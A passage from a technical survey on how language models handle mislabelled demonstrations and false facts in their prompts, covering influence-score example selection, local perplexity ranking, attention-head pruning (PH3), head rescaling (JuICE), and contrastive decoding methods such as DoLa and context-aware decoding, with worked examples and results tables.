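A different strategy leaves the labels as they are and chooses which examples to use. Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, score each candidate by estimating how much it would help a model that trained on it. They fine-tune a small model, RoBERTa, on the candidates and compute

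benefit of a candidate = gᵀ · H⁻¹ · c

Here c is the gradient of the loss on the candidate, the direction in which a change to the model's weights raises that loss fastest. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on a set of labelled validation questions, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If g and c point the same way after the adjustment by H, training on the candidate also lowers the validation loss. Training on a mislabelled candidate tends to raise the validation loss, which gives the candidate a negative score.

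This worked well for detecting mislabelled examples when 20% of the labels in four two-class datasets were flipped. Of the 100 examples it ranked as most suspect, 54 to 96% were mislabelled, depending on the dataset and how H was approximated.

Using the scores to improve answers was harder. The next table gives accuracy for Llama-2-13b-chat, averaged over the four datasets. The two columns use different measures of how similar a candidate is to the question. The influence scores use an approximation called DataInf.

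| How the examples are chosen | Cosine similarity | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| Remove a random 10% of candidates, then similarity | 73.7 | 72.8 |
| Remove the 10% with the worst influence, then similarity | 73.8 | 72.9 |
| Average of influence and similarity | 77.0 | 77.1 |

Removing the suspected examples did no better than removing candidates at random. One reason is that many errors can remain after filtering. If 20% of the labels are wrong and a detector removes half of those without removing any correct ones, 11% of the remaining labels are still wrong. A prompt with four examples would then contain at least one error 38% of the time, down from 59%. Askari and colleagues add that some of the discarded examples may have been helpful despite their labels.

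Averaging the two scores raised accuracy by about three points, mostly because of film reviews, where it rose from the low 80s to about 90%. Results on single datasets are erratic. Removing a random tenth of the candidates lowered one result from 74.6% to 65.2%, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

Both approaches require labelled data that someone trusts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, avoid this by using the language model's own perplexity. An example with a wrong answer tends to have higher perplexity, but so does one with a difficult question. Their method, Local Perplexity Ranking, therefore compares each example only with similar ones:

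1. Find the selected example's nearest neighbours in the collection.
2. Compute the perplexity of each question together with its answer, and rank the group.
3. If the selected example is in the less likely half, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the other half.

Suppose the example asks for the smallest unit of an organ and gives the answer "Earth". Its perplexity is 60, and its four neighbours have perplexities of 22, 25, 31 and 70. It ranks fourth lowest of the five, so the method replaces it.

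When 60% of the answers in SCIQ, a set of science questions, were replaced with irrelevant ones, the method raised Llama-2-7B's share of exactly correct answers from 29.3% to 48.1%. The method assumes that most of the collection is correct, but it seems to tolerate some violation of that assumption, since most of the answers in this test were wrong. Plausible mistakes are harder to catch, because their perplexity is closer to that of right answers. Gao and colleagues also found that adding examples did not help, since prompts with eight noisy examples generally did worse than prompts with two.

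A newer method, from *You Only Edit Once* (2026), edits the prompt separately for each question. An editor model gets the question, the selected examples and some spare candidates, and may keep the selection, delete one example or replace one. A single edit would be enough for a single wrong example if the editor picks that example. Its instructions are to look for examples that are irrelevant, redundant, misleading or too long, so a wrong label is one of several reasons for an edit.

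### Errors that only the other examples reveal

These methods don't transfer easily to operator induction. Taken alone, "7 ? 2 = 5" is a correct subtraction, and it is wrong only because the other three examples are additions. Ranking by perplexity would give no basis for flagging it. Kang and colleagues' corrector processes the whole list at once, but it learns from clean examples of the same task, and a user with a newly invented rule may have none.

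The model itself could check the examples by hiding each answer in turn and predicting it from the remaining examples. When the subtraction's answer is hidden, the other three examples agree, so the model would probably predict 9, which would expose the 5 as an error. But the subtraction is one of the three remaining examples whenever an addition's answer is hidden, so it would sometimes mislead the model into flagging a correct answer.

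*Contextual Drag* (2026) describes this difficulty in a related setting, where the prompt contains faulty draft solutions to a problem. Asking the model to revise the drafts gave mixed results, apparently because the errors also influenced the revision. Having the model write a general strategy without seeing the drafts, then use it to filter them, worked better. Both methods reduced the harm but did not eliminate it, and both required more computation per answer.

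Even a perfect check for errors would miss correct examples that lower a model's accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the inputs of examples and gave each new input its correct answer. Accuracy could still fall substantially on sentiment, logic and mathematics problems, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. Influence scores can in principle catch such examples because they measure an example's effect on other questions, whether or not its label is right, but computing them requires labelled questions from the same task.

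## Rescaling attention heads when a passage states a false fact

A model needs the examples in its prompt to do operator induction, but it can usually recall a well-known fact without the prompt. Even so, many models answer "Beijing" when a prompt states that the capital of France is Beijing and then asks for the capital of France.

Two methods correct answers that repeat a passage's false claim by changing the outputs of attention heads. PH3, from 2024, switches off heads that push the model towards the passage. JuICE, from 2025, runs the model twice and uses head outputs saved from the first run to correct the second. When a whole paragraph supported the false claim, three models gave the right answer less than 1% of the time, and JuICE raised this to between 73 and 85%. Neither method detects whether a passage is false, so the user has to decide that beforehand.

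### False labels and false statements

Permuted labels and false statements can both cause a knowledge conflict, in which the prompt disagrees with knowledge stored in the model's weights. In both cases, attention carries the error to the position where the model produces its answer.

A false statement contains an answer to the question, so a model can go wrong by copying one word. Mislabelled film reviews mislead a model less directly, because it has to generalise from them to the next review, and the harm grows with the number of examples.

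The passage may also be correct. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final. The model's parametric knowledge is that Argentina are the men's world champions, and a prompt that reports Spain's victory over Argentina should override it. Letting the prompt override the model's knowledge is harmful if an attacker has planted a false claim in the prompt.

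### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that state, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then ask for the capital of France. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence, so "Paris" is the memory answer and "Rome" is the context answer.

To trace where each answer comes from, they blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to one part of the text at a time. In GPT2-XL, the last position first collects what the question asks for ("capital"), then the country, and then, in the middle and late layers, the answer. When the model was answering from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. The model apparently gets the remembered answer from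 the country's name, because earlier feed-forward blocks have added facts about France to the vector at that position.

Jin and colleagues call the heads that bring in the memory answer memory heads, and those that bring in the context answer context heads. They find them with path patching, which measures the effect of one head while holding the others still. To test whether a head favours the context:

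1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which a meaningless placeholder replaces "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt once more. Hold every head at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

The head's score is

context score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the original run − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the patched run

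Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.60 and "Paris" 0.30 in the original run, and 0.45 and 0.40 in the patched run. The gap between them falls from 0.30 to 0.05, so the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, which means this head supports the context answer. For the memory score, the placeholder replaces "France" and the two cities swap places in the formula.

PH3 then prunes heads by zero ablation. To make the model answer from memory, it prunes the heads with the lowest memory scores, because those heads work against the memory answer. To make the model follow the passage, it prunes the heads with the lowest context scores. The researchers used 200 development questions to choose what share of heads to prune, and 5% usually worked well. That is 60 of GPT2-XL's 1,200 heads, or about 22 of GPT-J's, whereas Halawi and colleagues removed five.

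### What pruning achieved

On questions about capitals, PH3 raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. When used to favor the passage instead, it raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%.

The researchers scored the heads only on capitals and then tested the pruned models on other kinds of facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory for the unmodified model, the model instructed to ignore the passage, and the model with PH3.

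| Question | GPT-J: unmodified | GPT-J: instruction | GPT-J: PH3 | Llama-2-7B: unmodified | Llama-2-7B: instruction | Llama-2-7B: PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 37.5 | 29.8 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 36.0 | 98.1 |
| Official language | 41.5 | 23.1 | 63.3 | 18.8 | 40.0 | 73.7 |
| Country of a city | 54.0 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 52.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Continent of a country | 43.2 | 12.5 | 75.1 | 30.9 | 77.4 | 90.5 |

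Pruning the heads has some effect on every kind of fact, though in GPT-J the gain on countries is only five points. The instruction made GPT-J follow the passage more often on all four tasks. GPT-J was not trained to follow instructions, so this is a weak test of what a plain request could do in a chat model.

Jin and colleagues also pruned heads to make models rely more on context when answering ordinary questions with five retrieved passages, at least one of which was relevant. Pruning 3% of the heads raised the share of correct answers found by an average of 4.8 percentage points across three models, and adding an instruction to use the passages increased the gain to 6.2 points. Pruning 5% helped less. The researchers warn that the pruned heads may have other functions, and they did not test how pruning affects the models' other abilities.

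### Heads that change roles

PH3 assumes that a head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this by writing each fact in three ways:

- **No conflict:** the model has to complete "The name of the capital city of France is".
- **Sentence conflict:** a sentence that gives the capital as Beijing comes first.
- **Paragraph conflict:** the false sentence comes with several others that support it, for example by describing Beijing as the heart of France.

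They then removed heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer's probability in sentence conflicts.

| Head | Sentence conflict: false answer | Sentence conflict: right answer | Paragraph conflict: false answer | Paragraph conflict: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
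| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these four heads context heads because removing them favours the context. In PH3's terms they are memory heads, since they normally support the answer from the model's memory. Two of the four reverse their role when a whole paragraph, rather than a sentence, states the false fact. Removing head 3 in layer 9 makes the right answer less likely after a false sentence but more likely after a false paragraph, so neither always pruning it nor always keeping it suits both prompts.

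The same problem affects larger parts of the model. In only six of Gemma's 26 layers did removing the attention block make the right answer more likely in all three kinds of prompt, and removing the feed-forward block did so in only one. Li and colleagues call this mixing of roles the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory.

Removing more heads can also undo part of the gain. The researchers ranked heads by how much removing each one alone raised the probability of the right answer in paragraph conflicts, then removed the top-ranked ones together. The probability was 0.03 in the unmodified model, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three and 0.14 without the top ten. Each removal changes the input to later heads, so a later head may no longer do what it did when the researchers tested it alone.

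### Running the model twice

JuICE, short for Just Run Twice, deals with these two problems separately. It first chooses heads whose effect is consistent:

1. Take four facts, and write each one in the three ways described above.
2. For each head, scale the output up and then down by several factors, and record how the probability of the wanted answer changes.
3. Discard a head for that direction of scaling if the change is negative in any of the three kinds of prompt.
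4. Add up the remaining heads' changes and keep the K best heads for amplifying and the K best for weakening. K is 5 in the smaller models and 10 in the larger ones.

Suppose scaling up one head changes the right answer's probability by +0.02, +0.10 and +0.05 in the three kinds of prompt, and scaling up another changes it by +0.01, +0.30 and −0.04. The second head has the larger total, but JuICE drops it because scaling it up lowers the right answer's probability in the third kind, paragraph conflicts.

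The model then processes each new prompt twice. The first run is unmodified and saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, each chosen head's output becomes

new output = output in the second run + β × output saved from the first run

The factor β is positive (up to 5) for heads that JuICE amplifies and negative (down to −3) for heads it weakens. The researchers tuned both values on validation data, so JuICE needs labelled data beyond the four facts used to choose the heads.

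The reason for the second run is easiest to see in a model with two heads, which Li and colleagues analysed mathematically. Together the early and late heads form an induction mechanism like the one Olsson and colleagues described, which lets the late head copy "Beijing". The late head can also recall "Paris" from the word "France". Here are invented scores for the late head's output:

| | Beijing | Paris |
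|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4 | 1 |
| Early head removed | 0 | 3 |
| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| JuICE with β = −1 for both heads | −4 | 2 |

In the unmodified model both heads support "Beijing", so a search for heads to remove would select both. But once the early head is removed, the late head can't find the token to copy and recalls "Paris" instead, so removing it too deletes the right answer. JuICE cancels the early head, so in the second run the late head contributes 0 to "Beijing" and 3 to "Paris". Subtracting its saved output from the original run, 4 and 1, leaves −4 and 2. This removes what the head did when it was copying and keeps much of what it does afterwards. The proof covers a simplified network, but the argument explains how removals that help individually can fail together.

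### Results when the passage is false

The next table gives the percentage of factually correct answers, averaged over six kinds of facts. "One run" is a version of JuICE that chooses the heads the same way but rescales them directly in a single run. Here PH3 uses 200 samples to choose the heads.

| Model | Method | No conflict | Sentence conflict | Paragraph conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Unmodified | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
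| | Instruction | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unmodified | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| | Instruction | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| | PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| | One run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unmodified | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| | Instruction | 78.7 | 70.1 | 3.7 |
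| | PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| | One run | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| | JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

With JuICE, models answer almost as accurately after a false passage as they do without one. In paragraph conflicts, JuICE beats PH3 by 28 to 46 points. In sentence conflicts, it leads by 34 points on Gemma and 6 on Llama-3-8B, but PH3 does almost as well on Llama-2-7B. JuICE's second run helps most on Gemma, adding 16 points in sentence conflicts and 21 in paragraph conflicts.

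The figures also help answer the question Jin and colleagues left open about damage from pruning. On questions without a passage, PH3 lowers Gemma's accuracy by 17 points but changes the two Llama models' accuracy by only about two points in either direction. JuICE raises Llama-3-8B's accuracy on these questions by nearly six points. Almost all of that gain comes from questions about who wrote a book, where accuracy rises from 55.6% to 86.5%, so it is poor evidence of a general improvement in factual accuracy.

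JuICE is weaker on some other models. On Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, it reaches 53.4% in sentence conflicts and 50.2% in paragraph conflicts, compared with 62.4% for the unmodified model with no passage. On Olmo-7b, PH3 does slightly better than JuICE in sentence conflicts, 78.4% to 77.5%.

All six models in these tests are base models, so the instruction to ignore the passage is again an easy baseline to beat. Deleting the passage would be a stronger baseline. It would score 78.1% on Gemma, higher than JuICE's 75.3% and 73.4%, and needs only one run. On Llama-2-7B it would tie with JuICE. JuICE clearly wins only on Llama-3-8B, where the book questions account for most of the difference.

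### Other kinds of facts

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals, so the other five kinds of facts test whether the same heads work more broadly. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy in paragraph conflicts, where the unmodified model never scores above 0.7%. The last column gives the unmodified model's accuracy with no passage, which is roughly the best score to expect from answering by memory.

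| Kind of fact | PH3 | JuICE | Unmodified, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 90.2 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Official language | 84.0 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Athlete's sport | 37.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Author of a book | 70.9 | 88.5 | 81.4 |
| Company headquarters | 12.1 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Company founder | 32.6 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

JuICE recovers nearly all of the model's accuracy on every kind of fact. PH3 does well on official languages, which resemble capitals, but fails on company headquarters. But in sentence conflicts with this model, PH3 reached 74.0% on headquarters and JuICE 74.3%, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that PH3 transfers only between closely related facts is too strong for that setting. On Gemma, though, PH3 reached only 22.4% on headquarters in the same kind of conflict, compared with 60.0% for JuICE.

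Rewording the prompts also affects JuICE's accuracy. Li and colleagues kept the procedure the same but added openings such as "As we all know" to the statements and questions. In Llama-3-8B, JuICE's accuracy was then about 71% in both kinds of conflict, some 14 points below its scores on the original wording. The unmodified model scored under 2%.

### Making the model follow the passage

The same procedure can serve the opposite goal by selecting heads that make the context answer more likely. Li and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contradict the model's parametric knowledge, and on four tasks from MemoTrap, which asks for unusual endings to familiar text. One MemoTrap prompt asks the model to end the quote "Better late than" with "early", but the model's parametric knowledge makes "never" more likely.

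Another baseline, context-aware decoding, amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the passage. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, counting an answer as correct if it follows the prompt.

| Model | Unmodified | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 45.0 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
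| Llama-3-8B | 43.4 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

JuICE's largest gains are on proverb endings, the task the researchers used to choose the heads. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on it rises from 24.5% to 75.4%. JuICE's lead disappears on NQ-Swap, which is closer to everyday use because the model has to find an answer in a passage. It scores 35.3% on Llama-3-8B, against 34.7% for context-aware decoding, and trails that method by 11 to 24 points on Olmo-7b, Phi-2 and StableLM-2.

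### How stable the roles are

Studies from 2026 give further reasons to doubt that a head has one fixed role. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied contradictions within a model's parametric knowledge. They trained four models further on contradictory versions of real facts and on invented biographies, some of which gave two different universities or employers for the same person. For each contradiction, they identified the 30 heads that contributed most to each of the two answers. More than half of these heads contributed strongly to both.

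Amplifying the right heads with JuICE switched the model from one answer to the other in 84 to 99% of the invented cases, but in only 48 to 78% of the real ones. Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that mattered in at least half of the contradictions. Replacing the outputs of those heads with outputs from a model trained without the contradictions switched at most 29% of answers on real facts. They conclude that a single shared mechanism for resolving conflicts is unlikely, though they note that their search was coarse. Their prompts contained no false statement to copy, so the result doesn't contradict JuICE's success across different kinds of facts, which may come from rescaling heads that do copying in general.

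Fouilhé and colleagues didn't modify any heads, but they measured how easily 31 models shift between following the prompt and relying on memory. Replacing a false sentence with a paragraph supporting it made every model follow the prompt more often, by a median of 19 points. The wording of the question mattered even more. After a false statement, the chat-trained Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt asked "What is the capital of Poland?", but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

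Irrelevant text can also change how often a model follows a false statement. When the researchers inserted about 128 tokens on plant biology between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the statement rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B and fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B. Head scores from one template therefore describe the model's behaviour on that template, and anyone using PH3 or JuICE would need to choose and test heads on the prompts they expect.

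Chat training also changes how much a model relies on memory. In the same study, it lowered the use of memory by about 13 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) points to a puzzle, since instruction tuning mostly changes a model's lower and middle layers, whereas the heads that settle knowledge conflicts are in later ones. The late heads may stay much the same but receive different inputs. If so, heads chosen on a base model could still be the wrong ones for its chat version, because in Gemma a change of input was enough to reverse a head's role.

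### Which source to trust

Before using PH3 or JuICE, someone must decide whether the model should favour its memory or the passage. Each method selects one set of heads to favour memory and another to favour the passage, and neither checks which source is right. Li and colleagues say that there is no absolutely correct behaviour and leave the choice to the user and the application.

Whether a model should follow the passage or its memory depends on how accurate each is. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from memory and, when set to follow the passage, gives the passage's answer 95% of the time. If a share q of the passages are right, following them yields about 95q% correct answers, which is better than memory only when q is above 84%. On questions about company founders, Gemma answers 47% correctly without a passage, so the threshold would be about 49%. A user could do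 better than with either setting alone by relying on memory for capitals and on passages for company founders, but would need to know the model's accuracy on each topic and how reliable the passages are.

Neither method's tests show how much accuracy the model loses by relying on memory when the passage is right. All the passages in Li and colleagues' memory experiments were false, and Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model already answered correctly. With JuICE switched on, Gemma's accuracy on company founders was near 45%. If it stayed there when the passage was correct, the passage would be of little use.

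Rescaling the heads might be better than deleting a passage that contains one false claim among useful ones. But heads that copy the false claim may also copy the true ones, and the experiments used passages that made a single claim, with a single question about each. Li and colleagues list passages that are only partly irrelevant as future work.

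## Contrasting the last layer with an earlier one

PH3 and JuICE change a model's internal computation, whereas contrastive decoding compares two of the model's predictions for the next word and favours words whose probability rises from the first to the second. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) compares an earlier layer's prediction with the last layer's. It made Meta's first LLaMA models more truthful in 2023 but has done little for most newer models. After false demonstrations it would probably make errors more likely, because the late layers add the copied error. Context-aware decoding compares a run without the context with one that includes it. In tests with false passages, it made models repeat the false claims more often. Reversing it recovers right answers, but the model then loses much of the information in true passages.

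### How DoLa chooses a word

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, began with the observation that factual words take shape late. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing in the highest layers. Its predictions for words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, barely changed after the middle layers. The researchers concluded that late layers add factual knowledge, and they designed DoLa to amplify it. For each new token it works as follows:

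1. Take a set of candidate layers. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, these are the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half, whichever scores better on validation data.
2. Apply the logit lens at each candidate layer j and at the last layer N. This gives a probability distribution q over the next token for each layer.
3. Choose the candidate layer M whose distribution differs most from the last layer's.
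4. Discard every token whose probability at the last layer is less than a tenth of the top token's.
5. Give each remaining token x the score log(q_N(x) / q_M(x)), and turn the scores back into probabilities.

Step 3 measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ · Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ · Σ q · log(q/m)

Here m is the average of the two distributions, and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the last layer gives two labels probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence from the last layer is 0.046 for a candidate layer with 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.012 for one with 0.45 and 0.55, so DoLa would choose the first.

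Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 at both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.10 at the earlier layer to 0.35 at the last. Ordinary decoding chooses "Seattle". DoLa correctly chooses "Olympia", because the ratio is 3.5 for "Olympia" and 1 for "Seattle". Without the filter in step 4, an absurd token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would have a ratio of 100 and would be chosen instead.

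### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The other benchmarks are FACTOR (choosing the accurate continuation of a news text), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Each cell gives the score with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa. For written answers on TruthfulQA, the score is the share that are both truthful and informative.

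| Model | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers | FACTOR | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

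DoLa's large gains on written answers don't all come from improved factual accuracy. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-33B answered "I have no comment" 38% of the time, which counts as truthful but uninformative. DoLa cut this to 8%, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The combined score rose only because far more answers were informative.

DoLa adds only 1% to 8% to the time per token, but it needs a fairly capable model. On GPT2-Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it lowered the FACTOR score from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models know too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

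For TruthfulQA they used the benchmark's standard prompt, which places six solved examples before the question. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) used a prompt of the same kind in *Steering off Course* and report that all six examples have correct answers. Neither group tested DoLa with wrong examples, and no one else seems to have published such a test.

### Newer models

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from seven families. They tried several ranges of candidate layers and several strengths of the plausibility filter, and reported the best setting for each model. The table gives their scores as percentages, again with ordinary decoding first.

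| Model | TruthfulQA, best answer | TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral, 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo, 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2, 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
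| Llama 2, 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2, 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia improved clearly, but Pythia lost three points on FACTOR. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, even the best setting found lowered the probability of true answers by 17 points.

Part of the original gain also came from how Chuang and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers. They added up the log ratios over each answer's tokens without first turning them into probabilities. Log probabilities are never positive, but log ratios can be, so an answer may score higher just by being longer. If each token adds 0.2, a ten-token answer scores 2 and a five-token answer scores 1. Converting the ratios to probabilities first shrinks LLaMA-7B's gain on the middle measure from about 23 points to about 11. Chuang and colleagues had reported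 a similar difference in their appendix.

Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails on newer models because right and wrong answers begin to gain probability at the same layer. If both answers are equally unlikely before that layer, predictions from earlier layers can't help distinguish them.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results for 24 settings of layer contrast. The test used 200 questions that a model got wrong with high confidence and 200 that it got right with high confidence. In Mistral-7B, contrasting the last layer with layer 20 corrected 22 of the wrong answers but made 16 of the right ones wrong. Contrasting it with the next-to-last layer at low strength corrected none and made two right answers wrong.

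Several later methods replace the earlier layer's prediction or choose that layer differently. *PruneCD* (2025) contrasts the full model with a copy that lacks some layers, and raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 51.6% to 54.1%. *DeLTa* (2025) predicts the next word from the trend of the scores across layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose the earlier layer.

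### False demonstrations and the sign of the contrast

DoLa rewards whatever the late layers add. In GPT-J after false demonstrations, much of what they add is the copied error, as Halawi and colleagues showed by switching off the late attention heads. Here are invented probabilities for a question with two possible labels, in a prompt with false examples:

| | Correct label | Copied label |
|---|---|---|
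| Earlier layer | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Last layer | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Last ÷ earlier | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| DoLa | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| DoLa with the sign reversed | 0.78 | 0.22 |

DoLa raises the copied label's probability from 0.70 to 0.78. Both labels pass the plausibility filter, since 0.30 is well above a tenth of 0.70. Reversing the sign of the contrast gives each token the score log(q_M(x) / q_N(x)), where q_M is the earlier layer's distribution and q_N is the last layer's. This favors tokens that lose probability in the late layers. The ratio is 2 for the correct label and 0.57 for the copied one, so the correct label wins with probability 0.78. These results are predicted from DoLa's definition, and no experiment has confirmed them.

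The prediction holds whenever the earlier layer gives the correct label a higher probability than the copied one. DoLa divides the last layer's odds on the copied label (0.70/0.30 = 2.33) by the earlier layer's odds (0.40/0.60 = 0.67), which gives 3.5. The odds rise because the earlier layer's odds are below 1. If the earlier layer gave both labels the same probability, DoLa would reproduce the last layer's answer.

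Whether DoLa would choose such a layer depends on which layers are candidates. *PruneCD* reports that in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa's rule almost always picks the lowest candidate, which is layer 16 when the candidates are the upper half. In Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers, accuracy after false demonstrations diverges from accuracy after correct ones between layers 13 and 17. Layer 16 would therefore often still favour the right label. With candidates from the lower half, DoLa may choose the word embeddings, below the first layer, whose predictions contain little information about the task.

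Chuang and colleagues observed that words copied from the question settle by the middle layers, so the contrast should raise their scores only slightly. This need not contradict the prediction, because a label in a classification prompt is not a word from the question, and in GPT-J it is the late heads that promote the wrong label.

Reversing the contrast would damage ordinary factual recall. Suppose "Seattle" stays at 0.40 through the late layers while "Olympia", the correct answer, rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Ordinary decoding and DoLa both answer "Olympia". The reversed ratios are 1 for "Seattle" and 0.2 for "Olympia", so the reversed method answers "Seattle". In Jiao and colleagues' prompts with one wrong example, the correct operation also gained on the wrong one in the late layers, so reversal would probably favour the wrong operation there.

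A weighted version of the formula connects the reversed contrast to early exit. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025), which adapts DoLa to Google's T5 models, uses

new logits = logits at last layer + λ · (logits at last layer − logits at earlier layer)

With λ = 0, nothing changes. With λ = −1, the last layer cancels out, leaving only the earlier layer's logits, which is early exit. Values in between blend the two layers. In the example above, the correct label gets 0.44 at λ = −0.5, which is not enough, and 0.60 at λ = −1.

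The early-exit results therefore already test one point on the reversed scale, though with a fixed layer instead of one that DoLa chose. They showed a clear gain for GPT-J and almost none for GPT-NeoX. A small negative λ might lose less on ordinary questions than a full exit, but it would also recover fewer errors.

The plausibility filter limits what a reversed DoLa could recover. If the late layers have moved the copied label's probability to 0.95 and the correct label's to 0.05, the threshold is 0.095, so the filter discards the correct label before the contrast applies. Without the filter, the reversed ratio would boost any meaningless tokens that the earlier layer favours.

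DoLa's successors are likely to have the same difficulty. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) also subtracts shallow logits from deep ones. *DeLTa* extends the trend in logits across layers, so it would extend the trend towards the copied label.

### Comparing runs with and without the context

Context-aware decoding subtracts a whole run of the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that ignore a document they should use. For example, LLaMA answered that Argentina had won two World Cups even when the prompt contained a document listing three. The method runs the model once with the document and once without it, and combines the results:

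new logits = (1 + α) · logits with context − α · logits without context

A positive α further raises the probability of words that the document made more likely. At α = 1, LLaMA-30B's accuracy on NQ-Swap, where the right answer is whatever the altered passage states, rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On MemoTrap's unusual proverb endings, it rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Shi and colleagues treat the context as trustworthy throughout. The method needs two runs per token, so it takes about twice as long as ordinary decoding.

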